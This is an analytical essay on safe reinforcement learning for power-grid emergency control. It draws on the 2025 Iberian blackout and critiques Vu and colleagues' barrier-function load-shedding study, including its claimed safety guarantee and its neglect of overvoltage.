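The blackout also illustrates how hard it would be to build a simulator for training a grid controller. Rooftop solar systems disconnected in large numbers, but operators had almost no data on them. The owners of some larger generators had no fault recordings, so the panel could not find out why those generators disconnected, according to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). A simulator based on the written rules would have kept many of these plants running, so a policy with zero violations in the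 simulator could still have failed on the real grid.

### Limits that depend on how long a breach lasts

Under the European scale for classifying incidents, Spain had no voltage violation on 28 April 2025. The extract in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) explains that the voltage was above 1.1 per unit for 16 seconds, and the scale counts a violation only after more than 30 seconds. The event still received the highest rating because it was a blackout.

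A time threshold is reasonable in itself, because equipment can tolerate a high voltage briefly and a relay that reacted to every short spike would disconnect healthy plants. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, gives typical protection settings for Spanish wind and solar plants. On the 400 kV network, these plants disconnect after about one second at 1.11 per unit, or about 0.2 seconds at 1.2 per unit.

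A limit on total time above a threshold doesn't express such a rule. One excursion of 1.2 seconds at 1.11 per unit would disconnect the plant, whereas twelve separate excursions of 0.1 seconds would not, if the relay resets its timer in between. Both add up to 1.2 seconds. To distinguish them, the designer can add a timer $\tau$ to the state:

$$\tau_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\tau_t+\Delta t & \text{if the voltage is above the threshold,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

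where $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step. The constraint is then that $\tau$ stays below one second at every step.

The lower voltage limit after a short circuit should change over time. Voltage near the fault collapses whatever the controller does, so no controller could satisfy a rule that forbade every dip. Once protection clears the fault, motors that slowed down draw a heavy current as they speed up again. If the voltage stays low, motors can stall and keep it low, and more equipment may disconnect. The recovery standard that Vu and colleagues use therefore starts at a minimum of 0.7 per unit and rises in three steps to 0.95 over the first 1.5 seconds.

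With $b(t)$ for this minimum and $V_i(t)$ for the voltage at *bus* $i$ (a connection point in the network), the requirement is

$$V_i(t)\ge b(t)\quad\text{for every bus } i,\ \text{every time } t\ \text{and every fault on an agreed list.}$$

For this requirement, zero violation should mean that the voltage stays within a limit at every time step of every run, where the limit depends on the time since the fault. An average over faults doesn't fit, because a fast recovery from one fault doesn't help customers who lose power after another. The definition should also list the faults it covers, because some are so severe that no action could restore the voltage in time. The N−1 rule likewise specifies which failures the grid has to survive.

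### Emergency load shedding on a 39-bus grid

The 2020 load-shedding study by Vu and colleagues, which Bai and colleagues cite for the danger of violations, used a safety multiplier. The same team dropped it in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021). There, a penalty in the reward grows without limit as a voltage approaches its minimum:

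$$R(t)=r(t)-c_4\sum_i\frac{1}{(V_i(t)-b(t))^2}.$$

Here $r(t)$ is the ordinary reward, which penalises low voltages and the amount of demand cut, and $c_4$ is a weight.

Both versions use the same test grid, a standard model with 39 buses and 10 generators. The controller observes the voltages at four buses and the share of demand still connected at three of them. At each step it can cut up to 20% of the original demand at each of those three. The policy in the barrier version is a neural network with memory, which helps because the correct action depends on the time since the fault.

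The training method is *augmented random search*, which changes the network's parameters at random and keeps what works. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw several random directions in which to change the parameters. For each direction $\delta_i$, create one policy by moving along it and another by moving the opposite way.
2. Run every policy on simulated faults and average its rewards, giving $\bar R_{i+}$ and $\bar R_{i-}$.
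3. Keep the $b$ directions in which the better of the two policies earned the most.
4. Update the parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the difference in reward:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\big(\bar R_{i+}-\bar R_{i-}\big)\,\delta_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma_b$ measures the spread of the rewards.

This approach suits grid simulation because many computers can run the fault scenarios in parallel. Vu and colleagues used 27 processor cores and nine training scenarios, which combined three fault locations with fault durations of 0, 0.15 and 0.28 seconds. Only six scenarios included a fault, since a duration of zero means there was none.

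In the main test, a fault at bus 4 lasted 0.15 seconds, as in one of the training scenarios. Without emergency control, the voltages fell far short of the standard. With ordinary random search, three buses missed the 0.5-second deadline and two missed the 1.5-second deadline. With the barrier penalty, the voltages at all four observed buses recovered in time. The barrier penalty also led to better recovery than ordinary random search after a fault at bus 7, which was not in the training set.

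Existing relays, another baseline, cut demand in steps whenever the local voltage falls below a threshold, without coordinating between substations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), such a scheme failed to restore the voltage at bus 4 after a 0.08-second fault at bus 3, while ordinary random search succeeded.

These examples are encouraging but cover very few cases. Testing a single fault duration at every bus would take 39 simulations, and the barrier paper presents results for only two faults. It also doesn't report how much demand was cut in total. A controller can help the voltage recover by disconnecting more customers, so the curves alone don't show that this one balances safety and service better.

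### Does a bounded reward imply safety?

Vu and colleagues go further and argue that the barrier keeps voltages within their bounds with probability one, even during training. They reason that random search improves the expected reward, so the reward can't fall to minus infinity, as it would if a voltage reached a safety bound.

The last step doesn't follow, because the penalty is infinite only at the bound. If the minimum voltage is 0.8, voltages of 0.85 and 0.75 both have a penalty of 400 before weighting. A simulation that moves in discrete time steps can go from 0.85 to 0.75 without producing a large penalty.

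Even a constant voltage can go from permitted to forbidden without changing the barrier term. Suppose the voltage stays at 0.75 while the minimum rises from 0.7 to 0.8 at 0.33 seconds. The voltage is 0.05 above the minimum before that moment and 0.05 below it afterwards, so the penalty is 400 both times.

Below the bound, the barrier penalty shrinks as the voltage falls further. With a minimum of 0.9, it is 400 at a voltage of 0.85 but only 100 at 0.80, so the barrier term favours the lower voltage. The ordinary reward counteracts this with a penalty proportional to the shortfall. For this drop at one bus, the total reward favours the higher voltage only if the weight on the shortfall is more than 6,000 times $c_4$.

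Making the penalty large everywhere below the bound would repair part of the argument. Suppose every run with a breach loses at least $M$, and no other part of the reward is positive. If the expected total reward is at least $-R$, then

$$\Pr(\text{breach})\le\frac{R}{M}.$$

With $R=10$ and $M=1{,}000$, up to 1% of runs could still breach the limit. Only an infinite penalty would bring this bound to zero. Random search could not use one, because its update subtracts one reward from another, and the difference between two infinite losses is undefined.

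Training would not be safe even with an infinite penalty, because the algorithm has to run each altered policy to measure its reward. It also starts from small random parameters, not from a known safe policy. The average reward over nine scenarios can differ from the expected reward over all faults. If a policy fails in one fault out of a thousand, the nine scenarios will probably not include that fault.

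The barrier term may still encourage the controller to keep voltage well above the minimum, which would explain the better voltage curves. A control barrier function instead restricts each action before the controller takes it.

Both versions also neglect high voltage. The 2020 safety function has an upper limit of 1.5 per unit throughout the recovery. Its value is highest at the midpoint between its two limits, which moves upwards as the minimum rises:

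| Time after the fault clears | Minimum voltage | Voltage that the function rates safest |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.33 s | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 0.33 to 0.5 s | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 s | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| After 1.5 s | 0.95 | 1.225 |

On a 400 kV network, 1.225 per unit is 490 kV, far above the level at which Spanish plants disconnected. The barrier penalty sets no upper voltage limit. With a minimum voltage of 0.95 per unit, it falls from 100 at 1.05 per unit to 25 at 1.15. These functions suit the low-voltage emergencies that Vu and colleagues studied, but a controller that satisfied them perfectly could worsen an overvoltage by shedding load.

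The 2020 paper constrains the function's expected value. More than 1.5 seconds after a fault, the function is 0.025 at a voltage of 1.0 and about −0.011 at 0.93. One run that settles at nominal voltage can therefore offset two that stay below the required 0.95.

### Other grid tasks

Everyday voltage control involves both hard limits and budgets. The voltage limit has to hold at each bus separately. If one bus is at 440 kV and another is at 380 kV, their average of 410 kV looks normal, but surplus reactive power at the first bus can't easily travel to the second if they are far apart. A single Lagrange multiplier on the average voltage would therefore fail to penalize a dangerous voltage at an individual bus.

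A multiplier is better suited to limiting wear. Tap changers, which adjust the ratios of transformers, help control voltage, but they are mechanical and wear out if operators adjust them too often. Making fewer adjustments one day can reasonably offset extra ones the day before. A designer could therefore put a multiplier on the average number of adjustments and use a safety filter for the voltage limits.

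*Dispatch* means deciding how much each power station should produce. A *projection*, which replaces a proposed action with the nearest permitted one, can enforce simple limits on dispatch exactly. Suppose demand is 100 MW and a policy proposes 60 MW from one station and 50 MW from another. The nearest pair that meets demand is 55 and 45 MW. If the first station can produce at most 52 MW, the projection gives 52 and 48 MW.

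This guarantees that the current step is within limits, but the next one may not be. If the two stations can together raise their output by only 10 MW per step and demand is about to rise by 15 MW, no choice at the next step can meet demand. The filter therefore has to account for later steps too, as with the braking car.

*Topology control* changes which lines are in service. The choices are discrete, so a controller can't make a small correction to an unsafe one. A filter could instead simulate the failure of each element in turn after a proposed switching action, and reject the action if any of these failures would cause an overload. For a grid of 1,000 elements, this takes about 1,000 simulations per action. Checking all pairs of failures would take another 499,500.

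Such a filter depends on a complete list of failures and an accurate model of what follows them. According to Digital Substation, operators' coordination calculations had indicated that the Spanish grid was N−1 secure on the morning of the blackout. A controller that filtered its actions with the same calculations might have approved the switching that raised the voltage. Reconnecting lines normally strengthens a grid, and the calculations would have revealed the danger only if they had included the incorrect protection settings and the missing voltage support.

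### What operators use

The automatic defences that operated in Spain and Portugal follow fixed rules. Load shedding starts when the frequency falls below set levels, and relays disconnect equipment when a voltage or current crosses a threshold. Vu and colleagues say that load shedding by low-voltage relays is widely used in the industry. They tested their own learned controllers in simulation.

Automation simpler than reinforcement learning could have addressed several of the weaknesses in Spain. Bialek notes that about half of the reactors in France can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. In Portugal, renewable plants larger than 1 MW already contributed to voltage control, and the country had no voltage problem of its own before the Spanish collapse reached it. Spain began authorising renewable plants to do the same in October 2025. The panel also recommends switching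 reactors automatically and checking protection settings, and ENTSO-E considers the solutions already technically feasible.

Learning has a clearer advantage in deciding how much demand to cut at each substation, because relays that respond only to local voltage can disconnect more customers than necessary. An operator could let a learned policy propose the cuts and keep fixed protection as a backup. The Iberian load-shedding schemes worked as designed but failed to stop the collapse, so the backup would also have to detect when disconnecting customers is the wrong response.
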